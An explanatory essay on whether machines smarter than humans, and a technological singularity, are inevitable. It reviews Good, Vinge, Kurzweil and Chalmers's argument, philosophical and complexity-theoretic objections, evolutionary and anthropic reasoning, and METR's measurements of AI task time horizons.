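# Is the technological singularity inevitable? The case for expecting machines smarter than humans

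## What is the technological singularity, and what would make it inevitable?

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which machines become smarter than humans and change then comes faster than people can follow. In the strong version, the first machine smarter than its makers designs a still smarter one, which designs another, until machines are far more intelligent than any human. Writers have predicted dates for the singularity since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Many of these writers also call it inevitable, which can mean several quite different things.

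### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported an early use of the word for human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial essay on his friend, who had helped found the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue as we know them. His one-sentence account does not mention intelligent machines.

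The idea that machines would surpass humans came from other writers. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, remarked in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early arguments about AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good then proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning.

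Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's idea. By his own account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the arrival of intelligences greater than ours to the centre of a black hole, which no outsider can see into. He also complained, as a writer, that a novelist who wanted to set a readable story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

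Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. He also included Good's proviso, which later quotations often drop, that this machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, but Vinge considered smarter minds essential to the singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without them.

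The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, described a future period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He reasoned from history, whereas Good had reasoned from what a smart machine could do. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by the research group AI Impacts, traces his date of about 2045 largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware. He has kept to that date. The official page for his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, forecasts AI above human level by the end of this decade and, by 2045, a millionfold gain in human intelligence from connecting brains to the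 cloud.

### Three senses of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, complained that people confuse three separate ideas that are all called the singularity. Yudkowsky (2007) called them accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a modest and a strong form.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. In this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when a given invention will arrive.

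In Vinge's sense, the singularity is an event horizon. On this view, humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and the future will differ in kind from the past once technology improves on human intelligence. In its strong form, this means nobody can predict anything beyond that point, just as you couldn't know where a chess program will move unless you played as well as it does.

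In Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this idea, the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest forms support one another while the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 is predicting a period that, on the strong horizon view, nobody can predict. They also assume a steady pace, which a chain reaction would disrupt.

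Whether the singularity is intelligible may also depend on whether one takes part in it. In a 2008 interview republished in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to his view in 1982, arguing that participants would find the change smooth and intelligible. Vinge conceded that if humans grow smarter along the way, his point about unintelligibility may be moot.

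In a fourth, literal sense of "singularity", speed and intelligence go to infinity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. He supposes that computing speed doubles every two years and that machines as able as people now do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit, which would leave a great deal of room for improvement. He reserves the term "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion.

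The word "singularity" has lost favour among specialists because it has so many meanings. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of advanced AI, reports that researchers in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer use it much.

Machines could become smarter than people without an intelligence explosion. This would happen if engineers built a system more intelligent than any human, but each further gain was so much harder than the last that even this system improved only slowly. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), noted that most science fiction in this area concerns greater-than-human intelligence alone, which "falls short of a full singularity". Thorstad (2024) understands the singularity as a break in human history that follows an intelligence explosion, so a machine that was merely smarter than its makers would not amount to one. Vinding,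 in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, points out that AI could come to dominate the future without doing so soon or suddenly. Evidence that smarter-than-human machines are coming is therefore not yet evidence for an explosion, and a good argument against an explosion does not show that such machines won't be built.

### Machines are one route among several

Nothing in the idea of superhuman intelligence requires that it be artificial. Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce it:

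1. Computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. Large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
3. Interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

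The routes to the singularity that involve enhancing people belong to transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. Kurzweil, its best-known advocate in this debate, describes the body as frail and human thought as extremely slow, with basic neural operations several million times slower than electronic circuits. He expects the singularity to remove both limits and to complete a merger of people with their technology, after which there will be no distinction between human and machine. Kurzweil therefore treats the singularity and the transhumanist future as a single event. In Good's scenario, the singularity happens without the transhumanist future, because the machines improve one another while human intelligence stays the same.

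Vinge was more confident that superhuman intelligence would come because he saw four possible routes to it. This is reasonable, since any of them could succeed. But it also means that even if superhuman intelligence is coming, we can be less sure that machines will get there first, because another route might succeed before them.

### Chalmers's argument

In 2010, Chalmers set out to state the case for the machine route so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected. He began by defining three levels of AI. Human-level AI ("AI") is at least as intelligent as an average human. Smarter-than-human AI ("AI+") is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence ("AI++") is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions depend on intelligence being comparable across different kinds of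 system, which Chalmers acknowledged was a simplifying assumption that critics might dispute.

The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be smarter-than-human AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is smarter-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
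4. Therefore there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

He supported the first premise mainly by pointing to the possibility of simulating a brain. He based the second on the claim that engineers can usually extend a method that works, and the third on Good's reasoning about machines that design machines. A reader who accepts the first two premises but denies the third would expect machines smarter than humans but no intelligence explosion.

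To be cautious, Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Good had expected his machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later disowned. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 above one half. The long time frame protects the argument from a missed date, but it also means that nobody now alive could see the prediction fail.

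Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war that wrecks the laboratories or a shortage of some resource. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest, or decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research.

In Chalmers's published article, a defeater has to stop people from exercising an ability they really possess. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That reading, which he gave in an objection on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, would make the argument trivially true. He also complained that Chalmers had refused to define his levels of AI,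 but the article does define them. Under the article's definition of a defeater, if people can't build human-level AI because brains do something that no artefact can reproduce, the first premise is false. Similarly, the third premise is false if greater intelligence brings little extra skill at designing minds. Chalmers admitted that the boundary is sometimes unclear, since a severe shortage of resources might count as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the ability.

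By Chalmers's rough count, four of the commentators on the article thought a singularity likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected the idea outright.

### What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls the singularity inevitable may mean only that no law of nature forbids machines smarter than people, so somebody could build them with enough time and effort. This is the weakest reading of "inevitable", and it is too weak for the word, since many possible things never happen.

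Chalmers argued for a stronger claim, that the singularity is the default outcome and will happen unless something stops it. This is a substantial claim about where present abilities lead, but it leaves open how often something stops such developments.

The strongest claim about the singularity is that nothing can stop it. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because he thought competition between states and between firms would make it unstoppable. He allowed, however, that machine minds might prove impossible, in which case it would never happen. The physicist Frank Tipler went further and derived the singularity from physics, using a premise about the fate of the universe that hardly anyone else in the debate needs. As Awret (2012) recounts in *Introduction*, Tipler's contribution to the debate over Chalmers's article argued that only an intelligence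 explosion could keep entropy in check in a contracting universe, so natural law makes the singularity inevitable.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz drew the distinction against Chalmers directly. On the reading in Prinz (2013), the argument makes superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", because a natural disaster or a lack of motivation could intervene, and how likely it is depends on how likely the defeaters are. (Prinz also inferred that superintelligence would not come in the lifetime of anyone now living. That does not follow, since "within centuries" sets an outer limit and is compatible with next year.)

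Simple arithmetic illustrates Prinz's point. The probability of superintelligence is at least the probability that no defeater occurs, multiplied by the probability that superintelligence arrives if none does. If, for example, Chalmers's three premises deserve 90% confidence and the chance of avoiding every defeater is 70%, the product is 63%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a war or a ban might only delay superintelligence, but it would still be well short of certainty. The 70% depends on wars, shortages and political decisions, which Chalmers agreed that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule out.

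## Can machines smarter than people be built at all?

Machines can bring about the singularity only if people can build one as intelligent as an average human and then improve on it until it is more intelligent than any human. Chalmers defended the possibility of human-level AI with two arguments, one from the brain and one from evolution. Neither relies on the performance of any existing AI system, and in 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

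### The emulation argument

The argument from the brain runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI (before long).

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and so can simulate anything made of them. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because something that behaves as a person does is at least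 as intelligent as a person, judged by behaviour.

The second premise is the weakest. Even if a simulation is possible in principle, nobody may ever build a computer large enough to run it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, judged that simulating an environment down to its smallest physical details would take an utterly infeasible amount of computing. A practical brain emulation would likewise have to leave out most of the physics and simulate neurons or something coarser. Whether a brain simulated this way would still behave intelligently is an empirical question.

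Arkady Plotnitsky, a commentator on Chalmers's article, objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for this. He gave researchers until 2100 to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for the remaining structure of neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates. They are forecasts about neuroscience, and the philosophical argument doesn't support them.

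The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) raised the problem of cost in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. In theory, any general-purpose computer can run any computation, given unlimited memory and time. Kelly argues that in practice only brain-like tissue could think like a human at human speed, and that growing it would cost more than having a baby. If he is right, emulation may never be worth the expense. But he also expects silicon to produce large, complex minds unlike ours, so his objection applies to only one way of building intelligent machines.

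### Objections from logic, rules and understanding

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the brain can't be a machine because of a theorem proved by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the system can't prove. Lucas took a computer to be equivalent to such a system, and argued that a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, which the computer can't do. The usual reply is that the human knows the sentence is true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a human mind.

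The physicist Roger Penrose also denied that the brain runs an algorithm, and thought it relies on quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but adds that even if they succeed, a singularity doesn't require an ordinary computer. If brains get their intelligence from unusual physical processes, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. If Penrose were right, though, faster digital computers would bring human-level AI no closer, and engineers would first have to learn to control a kind of physics that nobody has shown the brain uses.

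Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator, aimed a version of this objection at superintelligence. He argued that humans belong to a higher class of systems, which can compute more than any ordinary computer, and that a system in the lower class can never create one in the higher. Chalmers answered that intelligence doesn't depend on which class a system belongs to. For all anyone knows, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the lower class, which would leave plenty of room there for minds smarter than Einstein's. He added that the limit applies to computers with only digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could manipulate physical objects might assemble a machine of the higher class, just as a person might.

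Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued in 1972 that human skill doesn't consist in following explicit rules, so a program made of such rules could not match it. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed for other mechanisms in the brain, such as networks of simple units with no rules written into them. Dreyfus's objection was serious when researchers were trying to write out knowledge by hand, but it has much less force against today's leading systems, which are neural networks that learn from data.

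John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a machine might behave exactly as a person does without being intelligent. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook, without understanding a word. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by retrieving stored replies. Chalmers believes that a system which copied the brain's internal organization as well as its behaviour would have a mind. So that his argument doesn't depend on this belief, he uses "intelligence" to refer only to behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that designed weapons or cured diseases would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

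This stipulation avoids the objections of Searle and Block, because they don't dispute the claim about behaviour. It doesn't answer Lucas, Penrose or Dreyfus, who expected machines to fail at things that people can do. It also leaves open whether the machine would be conscious, which matters a great deal to someone who hopes to live on as an emulation but doesn't affect whether machines will outperform people.

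Strong dualism is another objection that the stipulation doesn't rule out. On this view, a non-physical part of the mind influences the brain, so a purely physical copy would behave differently from the original. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. He also thinks engineers might be able to emulate even a non-physical influence. Someone who accepts strong dualism can therefore reject the emulation argument's first premise, but must then hold that the brain is an exception among organs.

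Several commentators said that AI would lack something human intelligence depends on. Susan Greenfield said it would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen a body, and Chris Nunn a culture. Chalmers responded that builders could supply these by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating the brain's physical and social surroundings along with the brain. This would make the project more expensive but not impossible.

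### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Hans Moravec had earlier drawn a comparison with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects proved heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

After hearing Chalmers's talk, Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that the evolutionary route jumbled together natural selection, artificial selection and evolution inside a computer. The complaint has some merit, because the argument can be read in two ways, which Shulman and Bostrom distinguish. The first is that engineers will run evolution again on computers. The second is that evolution's success shows only that the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers may solve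 it by any method.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's search. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised to 10²⁵ to include other animals. Simulating a neuron in real time takes anywhere from a few operations per second to about 10¹⁰, depending on the level of detail. They calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. (Multiplying their inputs gives a low end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computing power was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so a century of progress would multiply it by only about 10¹⁵.

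Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution isn't directed at intelligence, much of its selection goes toward things like immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by five powers of ten or twenty-five, and they doubted that the plan to rerun evolution could succeed. The more general reading doesn't depend on these numbers, but it needs a reason to think that engineers are good at solving problems of this kind, and the history of life can't provide one.

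### Would we notice if intelligence were a fluke?

Both readings assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom argue that our own existence may not show this, because of an observer-selection effect. Evolved observers exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence, so they will all find that it did, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

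How much the effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

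Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved doesn't tell us whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, since all evolved observers find themselves on a planet where it did. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence settles the matter in favor of "easy", almost regardless of the other evidence, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that self-indication also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that we live in one.

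Someone who relies on self-sampling needs other evidence, such as intelligence that evolved independently in other animals. Octopuses have sophisticated nervous systems and good memories, and they can use tools, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Selection effects guarantee only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, so its appearance in other branches of the tree of life suggests that the steps from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain were probably not flukes. However, all these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons themselves could have been a fluke, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

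The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we only hear about burglars who succeed. In those cases, each hard lock will have taken about as long as the others, however hard it was, and about that much time will be left at the end. If there were many hard locks, little time would be left. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that if evolution had to pass seven hard steps, like the hard locks, only 21% of planets like ours that produced intelligence would have done so this early. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

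Brandon Carter, the physicist who devised this model, had used it to argue that intelligence is rare, since evolution took so much of the available time to produce it on Earth. The evidence therefore counts against a long series of lucky accidents, especially recent ones, but is compatible with a few early ones. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it.

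Chalmers largely agreed. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and accepted the evidence from octopuses, but he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role behind emulation because of doubts about selection effects and about whether people could reproduce anything as complex as evolution. This seems right, because researchers can study the human brain without repeating the evolutionary search that produced it, however unlikely that search was to succeed.

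### A claimed proof that learning can't work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no feasible computer can solve large cases. If they are right, machine learning, the method behind today's AI, can't produce human-level AI at any realistic scale.

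They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what a human did in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ the ones that count as human-like in situation *s*, and *A*(*s*) what the program does. Then the program must satisfy

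Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε

where the first term on the right is the success rate of a random guess and ε is a small margin. She doesn't even need to succeed every time, so long as her chance of finding such a program is not negligible.

The proof connects this task to another that theorists already know to be hard. In that second task, you receive examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must say whether a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could use it to solve the second task too. Since no efficient method can solve that task, she can't have such a learning method.

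Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues starts with examples of human behaviour, but its formal part lets the examples come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and natural images have regularities that random dots don't. A method could learn from data with this kind of structure and still fail on data designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a code built to hide its input. Computer scientists have known for decades that some simple functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. To prove their result, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of these.

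Guerzhoy adds that the proof, if it worked, would work equally well with "human behaviour" replaced by "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning something as easy as telling whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to images, so they didn't have to search through all possible programs.

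A notice in the online Dutch studies journal Neerlandistiek (2024) for a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This condition makes the result easier to defend and much less worrying for designers of learning systems, who make such assumptions all the time.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claim as stated. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour can be learned efficiently, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. He says that anyone repairing their proof would have to define "human-like" behaviour mathematically and deal with the possibility that some learning method happens to suit it. Even a repaired proof would only be about imitating humans. A machine could be much better than people at science or engineering without being able to predict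 how a person would behave.

### From human-level to smarter-than-human

Even if human-level AI is possible, a machine more intelligent than any human might not be. Chalmers addresses this with the idea of an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, engineers will soon be able to extend it, and the result will be smarter-than-human AI. Most of this follows from the definition, but the claim that the method will be extendible needs support.

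Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. People reliably create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers notes that better sex doesn't produce smarter children. Plain brain emulation has the same limitation, because beyond a certain point, a better emulation of someone's brain is only a more faithful copy of that person. The copy could run on faster hardware, but Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so being faster doesn't make it smarter.

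In machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. In artificial evolution, they can improve the procedure for variation and selection or let it run for more generations. It would be strange if either approach could reach the level of an average human but go no further. Emulating a brain could also lead indirectly to a method that can be improved, because researchers could do experiments on the emulation that they can't do on a living brain, and use what they learned to modify it or design something better.

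Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that a modest extension is enough to get from human-level to smarter-than-human AI. Whether improvement continues beyond that depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that designing something smarter than ourselves would require us to understand our own minds completely. That would be a serious obstacle to writing an intelligent program line by line, but people can train or evolve a system without understanding how it works, let alone how they themselves work.

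Anyone who rejects this step must claim that humans are at some sort of ceiling. Chalmers considers three possibilities. We might be as intelligent as anything can be. We might be at a local peak, where no small change to a system like us would make it more intelligent, even though much more intelligent systems are possible. Or more intelligent systems might be possible, but we might only be able to create systems up to our own level of intelligence. Kelly asks what evidence there is that we are not at the maximum, given that every physical quantity we know of has a limit.

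There is some evidence that machines smarter than people can be built. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence has drawbacks for an animal, such as a brain that uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and natural selection stops favouring it when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. This trade-off roughly set the level of human intelligence, but it is different for a machine connected to a power station. McDermott himself thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. A more realistic worry is that progress could get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes a design worse, but a designer, unlike evolution, can abandon one approach and start on a quite different one.

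Chalmers also asks us to imagine a being that does in one second what the hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if no mind could use better methods than ours, a machine that thought this fast would be far more capable than any person.

### Is there one scale of intelligence?

All of this assumes that "more intelligent than a human" has a definite meaning, which Kelly denies. If intelligence were a single quantity, he says, we should be able to rank parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is better than us at arithmetic. Kelly thinks that minds combine many abilities and that engineers always have to trade one off against another. He expects AI to surpass people in many respects but doesn't expect any one system to do everything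 better. He compares this to physical strength, where machines as a class outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine outdoes an average person at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of this objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The possible goals and environments are enormously many, so reducing performance on all of them to one number requires deciding how to divide them up and how much each should count. Equally reasonable decisions will give very different rankings. Among humans, IQ scores may be a guide to other abilities, but a language model can score above the human average without the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in a person.

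Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that hardly any human would make. They conclude that a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks great general ability, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it. They add that an excellent result on one test doesn't prove that a system has such ability. They also think people will probably remain better than machines at some things for as long as the two are built differently.

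In his original article, Chalmers had anticipated the problem and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". He replaced it with specific capacities that can be compared between systems. Call one of them *G*, for example the ability to write programs. For any system *x*, let *G*(*x*) be how much of this capacity it has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest value of *G* among all the systems that *x* could create. The claim that people can build machines better than themselves at *G* is then simply

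*G*′(us) > *G*(us).

This requires no overall ranking of minds. The claim is already true for some capacities, since people have built machines that are better than they are at chess and arithmetic. For an intelligence explosion, *G* must also be a capacity that helps in creating more *G*, so programming is a better candidate than chess. *G* must also correlate with some capacity *H* that we care about, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and he warns that abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate in machines. The argument only needs them to correlate in one kind of machine that people are able to build.

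The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be biased towards humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so the conclusion would still matter.

The restatement answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it also changes the prediction. If Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about trade-offs, machines may never surpass us at everything. A machine could still be far better than any human at programming, mathematics and experimental design while failing at tasks that a child finds easy. Under Chalmers's original definition, it would be hard to say whether this machine was more intelligent than the most intelligent human. But it could take over designing its successors if none of its weaknesses interfered.

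## Does the record of AI progress point to machines smarter than people?

Chalmers made his case in 2010 without relying on any existing AI system. Today most people who expect machines smarter than humans base their case heavily on existing systems, reasoning that AI has improved quickly for years, so it will overtake us if it keeps improving.

Using past AI progress to predict when machines will be smarter than people requires a measure of general ability and not just skill at one kind of test, a trend that continues, and a point on the scale that means "smarter than people". So far, the evidence for a continuing trend is strong. The evidence that the tests measure general ability is weaker, and nobody has found a convincing point on the scale.

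### Time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts every task several times. The last step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out, is to fit a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time:

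*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* ln *t* − *a*))

Here *t* is the human time, *a* is higher for a more able system, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*b*). A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the system usually finishes several times faster.

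The table gives METR's results for some leading systems. The figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
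| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Time horizons doubled just over eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos, or once every four and a half months. METR's original paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year now.

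METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. To place a system on the scale, METR needs tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that the best systems couldn't do. For Claude Opus 4.6, as Lee notes, the confidence interval already ran from 5 to 66 hours, so part of its apparent leap over earlier systems may have been noise. Harder tasks are expensive to prepare. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

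METR added longer tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By that account, the trend continued after the old tasks ran out.

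It is still unclear how long a machine's time horizon would have to be for the machine to count as smarter than people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once used time horizons to predict when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

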